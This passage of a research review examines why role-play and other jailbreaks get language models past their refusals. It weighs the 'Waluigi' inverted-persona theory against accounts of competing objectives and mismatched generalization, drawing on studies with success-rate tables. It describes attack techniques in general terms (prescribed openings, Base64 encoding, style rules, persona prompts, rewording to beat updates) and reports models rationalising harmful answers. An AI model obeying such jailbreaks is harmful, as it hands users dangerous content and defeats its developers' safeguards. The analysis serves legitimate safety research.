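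They labelled every reply by hand as a refusal, a harmful answer to the request, or unclear. The labels don't record the answer's accuracy or tone, so the experiment shows how often refusals failed but not whether a hostile character was speaking.

These are selected results on the 32 requests, as the share of harmful answers:

| Type of prompt | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
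| Plain request | 3% | 3% | 0% |
| Prescribed opening | 28% | 22% | 0% |
| Same, with a plain greeting as the opening | 3% | 6% | 0% |
| Rules that exclude refusal wording | 28% | 25% | 16% |
| Same rules, inverted | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Request and reply in Base64 | 3% | 34% | 38% |
| Best combined attack with no assigned character | 3% | 94% | 84% |
| Villainous character | 97% | 75% | 0% |
| Openly evil character, in the user's message | 66% | 0% | 0% |
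| Openly evil character, in the system prompt | 88% | 53% | not tested |

The second and fourth attacks in the table each have an ablation, a version without the part thought to make the attack work. If any instruction about openings or style could distract a model from its safety training, these versions should have worked about as well as the originals. They worked less well, which supports the claim that the content of the instructions matters. The test of the opening is harder to interpret because the one Wei and colleagues prescribed sounded like a gleeful villain who had stopped caring about rules. Replacing it with a greeting therefore removed a hint of character along with the agreement. This problem does not affect the style rules or Base64.

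Combining attacks raised the success rate, though by less than expected from the odds formula. On GPT-4, the prescribed opening, the style rules and Base64 alone succeeded 22%, 25% and 34% of the time. If each multiplied the odds independently, starting from 3% for the plain request, the three together should have reached about 98%, but they reached 56%. The effects therefore seem to overlap, though this is only a rough check because rates averaged over 32 different requests are not the odds for any single one. Adding further constraints on style and format brought the rate to 94%.

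Claude v1.3 is the clearest evidence that jailbreaks do not depend on a character. Three of the four role-play attacks never worked on it. The fourth, which added a scripted rant to the role, succeeded on three requests according to the paper's detailed results, although its discussion gives 0% for all four. Under two of the attacks, Claude would not answer even a harmless question about a unicorn, so it was probably reacting to the role itself. Wei and colleagues cite evidence that Anthropic had trained it to refuse harmful role-play.

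Yet for every one of the 32 requests, at least one attack got a harmful answer from Claude. Role-play accounts for at most three of these, so attacks that assigned no character must have succeeded on at least 29. On the 317 further requests, two combined attacks with no assigned character succeeded 87% and 89% of the time, while the villainous character stayed at 0%. The combined attacks included a prescribed opening, whose exact wording the researchers withheld, but simpler methods worked without an opening that sounded like agreement. Hiding the request among unrelated tasks succeeded 47% of the time, and breaking up its sensitive words succeeded 59% of the time.

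GPT-3.5 Turbo shows the reverse pattern. It played the villain almost every time but could not understand the combined attacks, which contained Base64. So a model can be vulnerable to role-play but not to encoded prompts, or the other way round. We would not expect this if there were a single hidden character behind the Assistant. It makes sense if the success of each kind of attack depends on what the model can do and what its developer has trained it to refuse.

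The results for GPT-4 are harder to explain with a simple Waluigi effect. An openly remorseless and unethical character is about as close to the Assistant's opposite as a short prompt can get. This character failed on all 32 requests when its prompt was in the user's message, while another villain succeeded on 24. The first character succeeded on 17 when the researchers moved it to the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer places before the conversation, so GPT-4 could evidently play the part. One explanation is that instructions in the system prompt carried more weight against safety training, as the theory of competing objectives would suggest.

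Another possible explanation is that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 against the evil character's prompt as a user message. The prompt came from a public website where users rated jailbreaks, and it had one of the site's two top scores. A defender of the Waluigi effect could also argue that a model learns who the Assistant is from the system prompt, so that is the natural place to install the opposite character. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations because it used only one prompt for each character.

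Wei and colleagues claim only "indirect confirmation", because they could not inspect the models or their training data. The percentages are also out of date. In Franco's 2026 measurements, fixed disguises, including DAN-style role-play, almost never worked on two newer Claude models, which suggests that developers have since covered the familiar prompts.

### Newer tests of the two failures

If mismatched generalization is real, changing only the style of a request should weaken refusals, without a character to play or instructions that compete with safety. In *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models*, Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues (2025) tested this by having a language model rewrite 1,200 harmful requests from a standard safety benchmark as poems. They gave both versions to 25 models from nine companies. The share of unsafe replies rose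 from 8% for the original requests to 43% for the poems. Three language models graded the replies by majority vote, and people checked a sample.

The effect differed greatly between companies. The rate of unsafe replies rose from 10% for the original prompts to 72% for the poems with DeepSeek's models, from 1.8% to 8.7% with OpenAI's, and from 2.1% to 5.2% with Anthropic's. One small Anthropic model, Claude Haiku 4.5, gave slightly fewer unsafe replies to the poems than to the originals. Perhaps some companies' safety training covers more styles of writing, but outsiders cannot check that. Among OpenAI's three GPT-5 models, the rate for poems rose with model size, from 1.5% to 3.7% to 6.1%. This is similar to Base64, since a model has to understand a poem before it can act on it.

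Bisconti and colleagues compared the poems with the original requests but not with prose paraphrases by the same rewriting model, so some of the increase may come from softer or vaguer wording rather than verse.

Attacks that use narrative also have high success rates. In *From Adversarial Poetry to Adversarial Tales*, Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues (2026) placed harmful content in short stories and asked 26 models to analyse them. They report an average success rate of 71.3%, with individual models ranging from 33% (Claude Haiku 4.5) to 94% (two models). The average needs some caution, because they describe it in one place as covering all 40 stories and in others as covering the ten that worked best. The attack asks the model to act as a literary analyst, a role very unlike an evil alter ego.

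*Self-Jailbreaking* (Yong and Bach, 2025) also bears on whether safety can lose to a competing goal. It studied reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering. Developers had made them by further training ordinary chatbots on harmless material such as mathematics and code. Before that training, the chatbots gave harmful answers to fewer than 5% of 313 harmful requests. Afterwards, the rate was between 60% and 95%, with no jailbreak in the prompt. When asked directly, the retrained models still classified 95% to 99% of the requests as unsafe. In many cases, their reasoning mentioned the danger and then included an excuse, such as that the user might be a security professional.

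Safety seems to have been outweighed here, because the models could still recognise harm and answered anyway. But they may also have partly forgotten how to refuse, which is a separate skill from recognising harm. Yong and Bach describe the result as a more compliant persona, but an overly obliging assistant exaggerates the Assistant's helpfulness rather than inverting it. Adding about 50 examples of safe reasoning to the training of one such model brought its refusal rate above 95%. That result gives no evidence that extra safety training strengthens a hostile character.

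Shida, Imai and Kansa (2026), in *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment*, tested what a persona adds to a combined attack. They used 70 requests in seven areas on gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model with public weights. One technique alone succeeded in one area, and adding an expert persona raised this to two. Combining the same technique with a self-assessment task and no persona succeeded in five, and adding the persona to that pair made no difference. The researchers read this as mismatched generalization, arguing that the model had learned to resist the techniques separately but not together. They also describe the model as overloaded by competing tasks, which sounds more like safety training being outweighed. With seven areas and one model, the result is only suggestive.

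Openings may also matter because safety training mainly affects the start of a reply. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) compared safety-trained models token by token with counterparts that lacked this training, and found that it had mainly changed the first few tokens. As the researchers supplied more of the opening of a harmful answer, the chance that the model would continue harmfully rose from near zero to over 50%. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) reports the same pattern in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, whose divergence from the base model was about 1.8 at the start of the reply and about 0.5 later.

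A model that has to announce a character at the start of each reply would already be past the point where safety training had the most effect. That could explain part of DAN's success, whatever DAN's values were. It would also explain why a model that has begun to comply tends to continue, which an observer could mistake for a new personality.

Shallow training is common but not inevitable. *ShallowDefend* (2026) still describes it as normal in current models, and presents a method that moves the main change to the point where the model decides whether to answer. *SAVeR²* (2026) trains models to reason about safety and reports that they diverge greatly from the base model throughout replies to safety-related prompts, but change little elsewhere. If role-play works because training is shallow, models trained in these ways should resist it better, and characters who speak first in their own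 voice should lose most of their advantage.

### Could the theory ever fail?

This theory can fit many results because it has two explanations for why a jailbreak works. One can say that the prompt's instructions outweighed safety, or that the prompt was so strange that safety training did not reach it. Most jailbreaks contain instructions and are somewhat strange, so either explanation is usually available.

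Researchers classify similar attacks differently. In *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models*, Peláez-González, Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues (2025) agree with Wei and colleagues that DAN exploits competing objectives. But they classify attacks that write the start of the model's answer as mismatched generalization, whereas Wei and colleagues classify asking the model for a particular opening as competing objectives. The two attacks differ, but both rely on models rarely refusing after they have begun by agreeing. Peláez-González and colleagues also add a third cause, for harmful topics that training covered too thinly for refusals to withstand small changes of wording, and a category for attacks that combine causes.

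Stories pose a similar problem for the theory. *Jailbreak Mimicry* (2025) attributes the success of story-based jailbreaks to competing objectives, with the task of storytelling overriding safety. Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues explain poems mainly by mismatched generalization and stories partly by competing objectives, but concede that in practice both mechanisms "likely operate simultaneously" in each. They may well be right, but classifying an attack after it has worked explains little.

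The odds formula offers a stricter test, at least for models whose weights are public. Rafailov and colleagues show that one can turn the formula around and recover the reward from the probabilities before and after training. For complying and refusing, this gives

g = ln(odds before training) − ln(odds after training)

A researcher could give the same role-play prompt to a model before and after safety training and measure g. In the illustrative example, the story context would raise the odds before training and leave g at 6, while the unfamiliar format would leave those odds unchanged and reduce g to 2. If g were below zero for hostile replies, training would have made them more likely on that prompt. If this happened much more for the Assistant's opposite than for pirates and librarians, it would be strong evidence for the facilitation claim.

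Because the equation only divides a change in odds into two parts, an experiment cannot refute it. An experiment can only test a prediction, made in advance, about which part a given prompt will change. But raters reward obedience to harmless instructions, so a prompt like DAN may shrink the gap even on inputs that training covered well. To distinguish this from mismatched generalization, a researcher would need to know what the safety training contained, which companies rarely disclose.

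The ablations in *Jailbroken* are real tests of the theory because the researchers said in advance which parts of the attacks should matter. The results support the theory for the attacks tested, but they show much less about why an elaborate character works.

### Where the theories disagree

The theories predict different behavior when a role-play jailbreak succeeds, so comparing them requires looking at that behavior as well as success rates. The ordinary role-play account and the theory of failed safety training are compatible, since the first concerns which characters a model can play and the second concerns why training does not stop it from playing them. Both conflict with the Waluigi effect on several points. In the table, "unrequested malice" means hostility that neither the request nor the assigned character called for, and a "switch" means that the user drops the role or returns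 to ordinary requests. The last entry for the Waluigi effect depends on the persistence claim, which someone could reject while accepting the facilitation claim.

| Observation | Waluigi effect | Ordinary role-play account | Safety training outweighed or not reaching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrequested malice | Common, even when the role only drops a rule | Appears when similar characters in the training text tend to be hostile | Not expected; the reply supplies what the prompt asked for |
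| Attacks without characters | No clear reason to work, unless the wording hints at a rule-breaking speaker | Little to say about codes or unusual formats | Work whenever they outweigh safety training or fall outside it |
| More safety training | Makes the Assistant's opposite easier to elicit, more than other characters | Makes hostile characters rarer, though a suitable prompt can still produce them | Stops the kinds of attack it covers; others may still work |
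| Internal structure | A representation of the opposite closely tied to the Assistant's and strengthened by training | Many characters, with no special place for the opposite | Weaker signals of harm or refusal, with no change of character needed |
| Recovery after a switch | Poor; the hostile character persists | Good, as new text makes the Assistant likely again | Good once the pressure or odd format is gone, though earlier compliance left in the conversation may slow it |

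## What the jailbreak prompts written by users show

Throughout 2023, hundreds of users tried to get ChatGPT to drop its default character and posted their prompts online. If training the Assistant creates a hostile opposite, these users should have encountered it often, even when they only wanted an AI with fewer rules. Shen and colleagues collected the prompts, tested them on six models, and measured how hostile GPT-3.5's replies sounded.

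### A year of prompts in eleven families

Shen and colleagues gathered 15,140 prompts that people had shared between December 2022 and December 2023 on 14 sources, including Reddit forums, Discord servers and prompt-sharing websites. Users had identified 1,405 of them as jailbreaks. Most of the writers were amateurs. Of the 803 accounts that posted a jailbreak, 79% did so only once, though one Discord user refined and shared 36 jailbreaks over 250 days.

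The average jailbreak prompt was 555 tokens long, about one and a half times the length of an ordinary prompt. When the researchers mapped all the prompts by meaning, most jailbreaks were close to ordinary requests for ChatGPT to play a character in a game or story. Users were mostly adapting a technique that already worked for harmless fiction, as the ordinary role-play account predicts.

Shen and colleagues compared every pair of jailbreak prompts by edit distance, which counts the single-character changes needed to turn one text into the other. They linked pairs above a set level of similarity and used an algorithm to divide the resulting network into 131 families, which they call communities. About 91% of the families had fewer than nine prompts. The other eleven lasted longer and spread more widely.

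| Family | Main strategy |
|---|---|
| Basic | Turns ChatGPT into DAN, an AI with no rules |
| Advanced | Claims that a special developer mode is active, and demands an answer to everything |
| Start Prompt | Uses a distinctive opening to fix how ChatGPT will behave |
| Guidelines | Cancels the developer's instructions and supplies new ones |
| Toxic | Asks for swearing in every sentence |
| Opposite | Sets up the normal voice and another that opposes it |
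| Anarchy | Assigns a character with no morals |
| Virtualization | Hides the instructions inside an invented world |
| Exception | Declares the conversation exempt from the usual ethical rules |
| Narrative | Asks for answers in the style of a story |
| Fictional | Uses a fictional setting; "evil twin" is among its ten most distinctive terms |

In the most typical prompt of the "Opposite" family, the user asks for ChatGPT's normal answer and then for one from an AI without filters. This reverses only the readiness to refuse, although the family's name suggests a direct request for an inverted persona. According to Shen and colleagues, the second voice may also disparage the first one's replies, which is closer to real opposition. The "Anarchy" family goes further, since its most typical character approves of whatever is illegal or cruel. But it still has to answer every question the user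 asks, so it keeps the Assistant's helpfulness and reverses only its morals.

### How much the prompts added

Shen and colleagues tested five prompts from each of the eleven families. They combined each prompt with 390 questions, 30 on each of 13 topics that OpenAI's usage policy restricted, and ran each combination five times, for a total of 107,250 samples per model. They used another language model, ChatGLM, to label whether each reply answered the question. Its labels matched human labels on about 90% of a sample of 400.

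| Model | Plain question | Average with a jailbreak | Best prompt for each topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 (OpenAI) | 41.0% | 68.5% | 99.8% |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 44.2% | 68.5% | 99.9% |
| PaLM 2 (Google) | 52.8% | 55.5% | 91.0% |
| ChatGLM (Zhipu AI) | 59.7% | 68.1% | 97.3% |
| Vicuna (LMSYS) | 47.7% | 65.6% | 95.0% |
| Dolly (Databricks) | 85.7% | 87.0% | 93.9% |

These averages understate what the prompts did on dangerous topics, because the models answered many of the other questions without a jailbreak. GPT-3.5 usually refused plain questions about illegal activity, hate speech, malware, physical harm, fraud and privacy violations. On those six topics, the jailbreaks raised its average from 9% to 60%. On the other seven, which included legal advice and political campaigning, the average rose only from 69% to 76%.

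On requests about political campaigning, the jailbreaks lowered GPT-3.5's compliance rate from 97% to 90%. One prompt from the "Exception" family created a character whose only purpose was sexual. When the researchers asked it to write campaign emails, it declined because that was not its job, although GPT-3.5 wrote the same emails without the prompt. The refusal makes sense if the model was following the character's description, since a character simply released without restraint would have had no reason to refuse.

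Dolly is the most useful comparison. Databricks had trained it on 15,000 example exchanges written by employees, with no training on human preferences. The jailbreaks had almost no effect because Dolly had little safety training to overcome and already answered most questions without them. Vicuna had no preference training either, but its developers had trained it on 70,000 conversations between users and ChatGPT. It seems to have picked up some of ChatGPT's refusals, and the jailbreaks removed some of those refusals.

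These averages don't support the facilitation claim, since GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with a jailbreak still answered forbidden questions less often than Dolly did without one. With the best prompt for each topic, they answered more often than Dolly, but both are much larger models and better at following long instructions. The comparison is weak in any case, because Dolly is not an earlier version of GPT-3.5, and a model can answer a forbidden question without being hostile.

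### Hostility followed the request

Shen and colleagues also scored replies with Google's Perspective API, which estimates a text's toxicity on a scale from 0 to 1. They counted scores of 0.5 or higher as toxic. In the "Basic" family, which contains the original DAN and its close relatives, 0.01% of replies were toxic. The share was over 22% for the "Toxic" family, 19% for "Narrative" and 13% for "Opposite". Each family had 9,750 replies on one model, so that is about one toxic reply for "Basic" and more than 2,100 for "Toxic".

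This is the study's most direct evidence on inverted personas. If dropping one rule made the model adopt a persona opposite to the Assistant, DAN should have been abusive fairly often, but it almost never was. Shen and colleagues attribute the higher rates in the other three families to users' requests for swearing in every sentence or scorn for ChatGPT's normal replies, which would mean the model was hostile because it was following instructions.

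The explanation fits "Toxic" and "Opposite" well, but "Narrative" less clearly. Shen and colleagues describe that family elsewhere only as asking for a narrative style. If simply asking for a story made 19% of replies toxic, some of the hostility would be unrequested. That would still fit the ordinary role-play account, since many kinds of story contain abusive characters. Removing just the demand for swearing from a prompt would help settle the matter, but the study compares only whole families of prompts.

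One quoted reply shows that asking a model for a style of speech can also change the advice it gives. When a user asked about unexplained joint pain, the model, playing a "Toxic" role, swore at the user, recommended painkillers and then suggested cutting off the user's arms. The prompt had asked for foul language, and the model may have added the callous advice because foul-mouthed characters in fiction are often callous. The researchers did not count how often replies changed in this way.

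OpenAI's moderation filter, which checks text for hate, violence and sexual content, also shows the same effect. It blocked none of GPT-3.5's answers to health questions asked without a jailbreak prompt. With the most effective jailbreak prompt, it blocked enough answers to cut the success rate on these questions from 97% to 14%. That prompt's average success rate matches that of the best prompt in the "Advanced" family, whose prompts typically ask for swearing and allow offensive content. The filter was probably reacting to a style the user had requested, since the questions alone had not triggered it.

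Both tools measure wording rather than values. A calm, well-organised answer about how to defraud pensioners would score as harmless. Even the questions that asked for hateful material, which made up one in thirteen, cannot have raised DAN's score much. The "Anarchy" character has the worst values of any character in the eleven families, but its family is not among the three with the most toxic replies. Cleo Nardo's waluigi can also be polite. The toxicity result is therefore evidence against the idea that a rude opposite persona appears as soon as a rule is dropped. It does not rule out a polite one, which researchers could detect only by checking for deception or unrequested harmful suggestions.

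### What OpenAI's update of November 2023 changed

Shen and colleagues repeated the test on three versions of GPT-3.5. The average success rate of the main families was 68.5% on the March version and 67.1% on the June version, then fell to 10.3% on the 6 November version. The rate for plain questions hardly changed, from 41.0% to 41.6%. After the update, users were therefore more likely to get an answer by simply asking than by adding one of the old prompts.

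The updated model refused even to add one and one when the request came inside an old jailbreak prompt. It was evidently reacting to the jailbreak rather than the request, much as Claude v1.3 had refused harmless questions in certain roles. The jailbreak success rate also fell from 61.4% to 16.2% for a sample of prompts from smaller families, so the protection was not limited to a list of famous prompts. Outsiders cannot tell whether the protection came from training or from a separate filter.

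The researchers then reworded the main prompts by translating them into Chinese and back, having a language model paraphrase them, and adding random typos. Average success rose to between 27% and 39%, depending on the method, and it usually took fewer than ten tries to beat the original prompt. Rewording restored roughly 30% to 50% of what the update had removed, but the prompts still did worse than plain questions. Rewording worked much better for the most effective prompts.

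The typing errors are the most informative of these changes. Misspelling words in the DAN prompt doesn't change the character's personality or instructions, so if the update had made the character itself harder to elicit, the misspellings should not have brought it back. The result looks more like mismatched generalization, where the safeguard detected certain kinds of text but missed altered versions of them. There is also no sign that the extra protection made hostile characters easier to elicit, although success rates alone could not show that.

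### Users keep what works

A collection of shared prompts is not a fair sample of what people tried. Shen and colleagues suggest that an effective prompt spreads and gathers variants, while one that fails to catch on usually disappears soon after it is posted. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) used votes on JailbreakChat, a prompt-sharing website, to trace when particular prompts went viral in 2023. It modelled newcomers as choosing the prompts with the most votes and experienced users as choosing those gaining votes fastest. Both habits concentrate attention on a few prompts that have already succeeded.

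The number of role-play prompts in a collection is weak evidence of how well role-play works. Suppose users write 900 prompts with a character and 100 that put the request into code, and a tenth of each kind succeeds. If users share only the successes, the collection will contain 90 of the first kind and 10 of the second, although both are equally effective. Role-play may be popular simply because inventing a character takes no technical skill.

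Selection by users could also have lowered DAN's toxicity score. Most users wanted answers, so they had a reason to keep prompts that produced a friendly DAN and abandon those that produced an insulting one. But if dropping the Assistant's rules always made the chatbot hostile, selection could not have produced thousands of replies with almost no toxic ones. The result is therefore good evidence that a chatbot can drop the rules without becoming hostile, but weaker evidence about how often that happens when someone writes a new prompt.

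A later collection, *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024), avoids part of this problem by using private conversations instead of shared prompts. The researchers searched two large sets of chat logs from users who had not been asked to break the system. They took single-turn exchanges that OpenAI's moderation filter had flagged, ran the prompts through a lightly safety-trained model, and kept the 16,854 that drew a harmful reply. GPT-4 then listed the tactics in each prompt, starting from 35 that the researchers had identified by hand. This produced 105,438 tactics, which fell into 5,688 clusters.

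The logs record what people did without an audience, but the final set again contains only successful prompts, this time because it was built that way. It can't be used to measure how often role-play prompts fail. Prompts in the set rarely relied on a character alone. The average prompt combined about six tactics, including changes of style, format and genre, disclaimers and humour. The same analysis of 666 prompts from Shen and colleagues' collection gave an average of between six and seven. With so many tactics combined, the success of one of those prompts doesn't show how much its character contributed, if anything.

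The researchers also built a training set of 262,000 examples using these tactics, including harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. Models trained on more of this data were better at resisting both plain and disguised harmful requests, and they lost no general ability. Judging only by refusals, this is evidence against the idea that additional safety training strengthens a hidden character that these prompts bring out.

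*Guarding the Guardrails* (2025), a classification of jailbreak methods, still lists role-play among the most used approaches. Its examples are a malicious expert, a criminal and an AI without filters. It also cites an earlier scheme that divides invented AIs into superior, opposite and alternate versions of the model. A user who wants to get past a refusal can therefore ask the model to play a more powerful AI or a different one, not only an inverted Assistant.

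### Whether the answers were any good

A reply can answer a forbidden question and still be useless. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, argue that most earlier studies exaggerated the success of jailbreaks by counting any reply short of a refusal as a success. They paid five people to rate 1,361 replies from 0 to 1 by how much each would help someone with a harmful goal. A simple check for refusal phrases scored the replies 0.48 higher on average than the raters did.

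Souly and colleagues built a grader that came within about 0.01 of the human average. A language model decides whether the reply refuses, then rates how specific and how convincing it is. After rescaling both ratings to run from 0 to 1, the score is

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

The grader gives a score of 0 to both refusals and willing replies with no useful content. When it was used to test 37 jailbreak methods on 313 questions, only three methods averaged 0.40 or more on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The most effective methods overall used a language model to rewrite the request.

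Souly and colleagues also criticise the questions that Shen and colleagues used. One asked whether the user had cancer "based on these symptoms" without listing any. Souly and colleagues kept only 35 of the 390 questions after removing duplicates, questions that models answered readily, and questions with no checkable answer. The grader in the earlier study required an answer, not just the absence of a refusal, so its figures are more reliable than those from a check for refusal phrases would have been. Still, many of the successes it counted were answers to questions that needed no jailbreak or had no good answer.

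Jailbreaks can also lower the quality of answers from a model that is already willing to give them. Souly and colleagues ran the same jailbreaks on Dolphin, a model whose developers had removed its safety training. The methods that were best at overcoming refusals in ordinary chatbots tended to make Dolphin's answers worse. They also lowered GPT-4o's scores on harmless exam questions.

Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, measured this loss on questions with known answers. They trained or instructed versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 to refuse mathematics or biology, and then used jailbreaks to get answers anyway. The tax is the share of the original accuracy that disappears:

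tax = (original accuracy − accuracy when jailbroken) / original accuracy

The jailbreak tax is the share of a model's normal accuracy that is lost under a jailbreak, counting only replies in which the jailbreak got past the refusal. One automated rewriting method had a tax of 91%. The largest retrained model normally solved about 94% of a set of school mathematics problems, so a tax that size would leave it solving about 8%. Other methods barely reduced accuracy, and a method's success rate did not predict its tax. None of the eight methods was a persona prompt written by users.

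The errors behind these losses that Nikolić and colleagues print look like ordinary slips, rather than the deliberate wrong answers that an inverted persona, as the opposite of a helpful assistant, might give. In one, the model divided 20 shipments between different rates of pay for no reason and got the final sum wrong. A long prompt with many examples of compliance, and retraining that undid the refusals, both left accuracy mostly intact. If removing the refusals had produced a persona that answered wrongly on purpose, these methods should also have caused large losses.

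Results from stronger models make sabotage even less likely. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on science questions with five Claude models from Anthropic. The smallest, Haiku 4.5, lost 33.1% of its performance on average, and Opus 4.6 with maximum thinking time lost 7.7%. Role-play and similar prompts reduced performance by less than 10% on every model from Sonnet 4 upwards. A model struggling with a complicated prompt would become more accurate as its capability increased, but a deliberate saboteur would not. Longer jailbreaks also reduced performance more, which again suggests that the prompts burden the model rather than change its motive.

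Nikolić and colleagues had found no such benefit from size in Llama 3.1. The disagreement may come from method, since the two studies used different attacks, and Zhu and colleagues tried ten ways of asking each question and kept the best result. The results show that a capable model keeps its knowledge while playing a role. Because the questions were harmless, the results don't show how often the model would agree to use that knowledge for harm.

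The effect of a fictional scenario has to be measured against the plain request. Nguyen and colleagues tested a science-fiction scenario and graded the replies with scoring rules devised by Souly and colleagues. On Vicuna, the scenario succeeded 32% of the time, but the unchanged requests succeeded 24% of the time. On Llama 2 and Qwen3, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, the unchanged requests never succeeded, while the scenario succeeded 30% and 50% of the time, respectively. The fiction therefore made a large difference on Llama 2 and Qwen3 but a fairly small one on Vicuna, whose refusals were already weak.

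### Old prompts on new models

By 2026, the prompts that users had shared in 2023 hardly worked on some leading models. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* tests DAN-style role-play and five other fixed disguises, such as codes and encyclopedia articles. Of 46,956 attempts on each model, split equally among the six disguises, 80 succeeded on Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and 17 on its Fable 5. The study does not give a separate figure for role-play. Even if every success had come from the 7,826 role-play attempts, role-play would have worked about 1% of the time on Opus 4.8 and 0.2% on Fable 5.

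A reply counted as harmful only if at least four of five judge models classified it that way, and a looser rule would have given higher rates. Newer models are not always more resistant. The same study tested a single persuasive rewording of each request, written by a language model with techniques that could include role-play. The rewordings worked 0.4% of the time on Fable 5 and 7.6% of the time on the later Fable 5.1, though a different model wrote them for each test.

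*AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports finding many universal jailbreaks for xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, but none for Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It defines a universal jailbreak as a prompt that succeeds more than 75% of the time in at least one area of misuse. All four companies train their models to be helpful assistants. Such a wide gap would be surprising if that training always left an opposite character that was easy to elicit, but much less surprising if jailbreak success depends on how thoroughly each company guards against known kinds of attack.

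These rates describe a whole product, however, which may include filters that block requests or replies separately from the model. Under the strongest attack, which repeatedly rewrote each request, Opus 4.8 replied to 91% of attempts and Fable 5 to only 56%. The attack succeeded on 8.5% of all attempts against Opus 4.8 and 5.0% against Fable 5, but among the prompts that got a reply, the rates were nearly equal, at 10.1% and 9.7%. The study treated both models as black boxes, so its data don't show whether a missing reply came from the model's own refusal or from a filter.

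A filter can stop a hostile character from reaching the user without making the model any less likely to play it. That difference may not matter much to a company that wants to prevent misuse, but it is crucial to the question of an inverted persona. A success rate of 0.04% could mean that the model has stopped accepting such roles, or that it still accepts them and a good filter blocks the output. Researchers can tell which is true only if they can run the model without its filters, as they can when a developer publishes the weights.

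## What automated persona attacks show

Users mostly share the prompts that work, so their collections don't show how often an assigned character fails. Automated studies give a better estimate because a program writes the characters in bulk and the researchers count every attempt. In the best-known study, *Scalable and Transferable Black-Box Jailbreaks for Language Models via Persona Modulation* (Shah, Feuillade–Montixi and colleagues, 2023), a language model proposed characters to suit each harmful topic, a technique called persona modulation. If training the Assistant left one opposite character easy to elicit, this tailoring should be unnecessary, because the same villain would work for every topic.

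### A character for each topic

The researchers listed 43 kinds of content that AI companies' policies forbade, from promoting sexism to spreading malware. For each one, GPT-4 wrote a question, proposed five characters likely to give a harmful answer, and wrote three prompts for each character. The published example, for disinformation, is an aggressive propagandist. The researchers collected three replies to each prompt, or 45 per category and 1,935 per model. They kept the prompts private.

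They tested GPT-4 first and then used the same prompts on Anthropic's Claude 2 and on Vicuna-33B. For comparison, they asked each model every question 20 times without assigning it a character, which gave 860 replies per model.

| Model | Harmful replies without a character | Harmful replies with a character |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.23% | 42.48% |
| Claude 2 | 1.40% | 61.03% |
| Vicuna-33B | 0.23% | 35.92% |

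The figures given here match the paper's abstract and tables, but one passage swaps those for Claude 2 and Vicuna. The rates are averages over good and bad prompts, because the researchers did not pick the best of several tries.

In the published examples, all three models wrote hostile or cruel text in character. This is solid support for the availability claim, that a model can play a hostile character.

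The researchers wrote only one jailbreak by hand. It got GPT-4 to act as a research assistant, and in that role GPT-4 wrote all the other prompts. The whole attack therefore depended on a helpful assistant character with less caution than usual, which is closer to DAN than to a villain.

GPT-4 also graded the replies. It saw each reply without the question and decided whether the text contained harmful content on the topic. To check it, the researchers labelled 300 replies by hand and found 120 harmful ones. The grader's precision was 0.91, meaning that 91% of the replies it marked as harmful really were. Its recall was 0.66, meaning that it caught only 66% of the harmful replies. A simple correction for both errors is

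true share ≈ measured share × precision / recall

For GPT-4 with characters, this gives about 59% instead of 42%. Shah and colleagues call their rates a lower bound because the grader missed so many harmful replies.

The correction is rough because the grader's precision depends on how common harmful replies are. In the sample, the grader marked about 8 of the 180 harmless replies as harmful. At that rate, it would have marked about 38 of the 860 replies GPT-4 gave without a character, but it marked only two. So most of the false alarms probably came from replies in character, perhaps because the grader sometimes marked replies as harmful when only their tone was harsh.

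### What the low baseline measures

Shah and colleagues report that harmful replies from GPT-4 were 185 times as common with the characters as without them. Many of the questions contained nothing for the model to refuse, so this increase doesn't measure how many refusals the characters overcame. The sexism question was about the roles of men and women in society, the academic cheating question was about how to get ahead in one's studies, and the animal abuse question was a request to describe a person with an animal. GPT-4's safeguards stopped it from writing more explicit questions. The researchers list this as a limitation and give the example of a question about population control, which stood in for genocide.

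A chatbot without a character usually gives harmless answers to such questions, which are themselves harmless. The study's baseline combines these answers with refusals and does not count them separately. A persona can therefore raise the rate of harmful answers without overcoming any refusals, just as a burglar asked about his evening plans will mention crimes far more often than a gardener, even if the gardener is not reluctant to discuss them.

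The ratio is also unstable because it depends on just two harmful replies out of 860. With one such reply, the increase would have been about 365-fold, and with three, about 122-fold. Claude 2 had the highest rate with characters but only a 44-fold increase, because 12 of its replies without a character counted as harmful. The difference in percentage points is more stable, but it still measures how much the characters changed the content of the replies, not how often they overcame a refusal.

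The innocent questions may also explain why Shah and colleagues' results conflict with the *Jailbroken* experiment, in which Claude v1.3 almost never gave a harmful answer when playing a villain. The *Jailbroken* requests were openly harmful, so Claude v1.3 had two warnings, the role and the request, while Claude 2 often had only the role. The comparison is loose because Claude 2 was a newer model and Shah and colleagues tailored their characters.

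The study does include some clear cases where refusals were overcome. When a person edited GPT-4's characters and continued the conversation, the researchers obtained instructions for making drugs and bombs. They give these as examples and report no success rate.

### The missing harmless character

Adding a character to a prompt makes the prompt longer, gives the model a part to perform, and assigns that part certain values. A researcher could test which change matters by asking the same questions while the model plays a harmless character, such as a patient schoolteacher. Shah and colleagues did not include such a control.

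*The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) partly fills the gap. The researchers gave seven open models ordinary personalities, based on the five broad traits that psychologists use to describe people. They then made plainly harmful requests without any other jailbreak, and none succeeded. Playing a part is therefore not enough by itself, at least for openly harmful requests to these models. The personas in Shah and colleagues' study probably worked because of their particular character.

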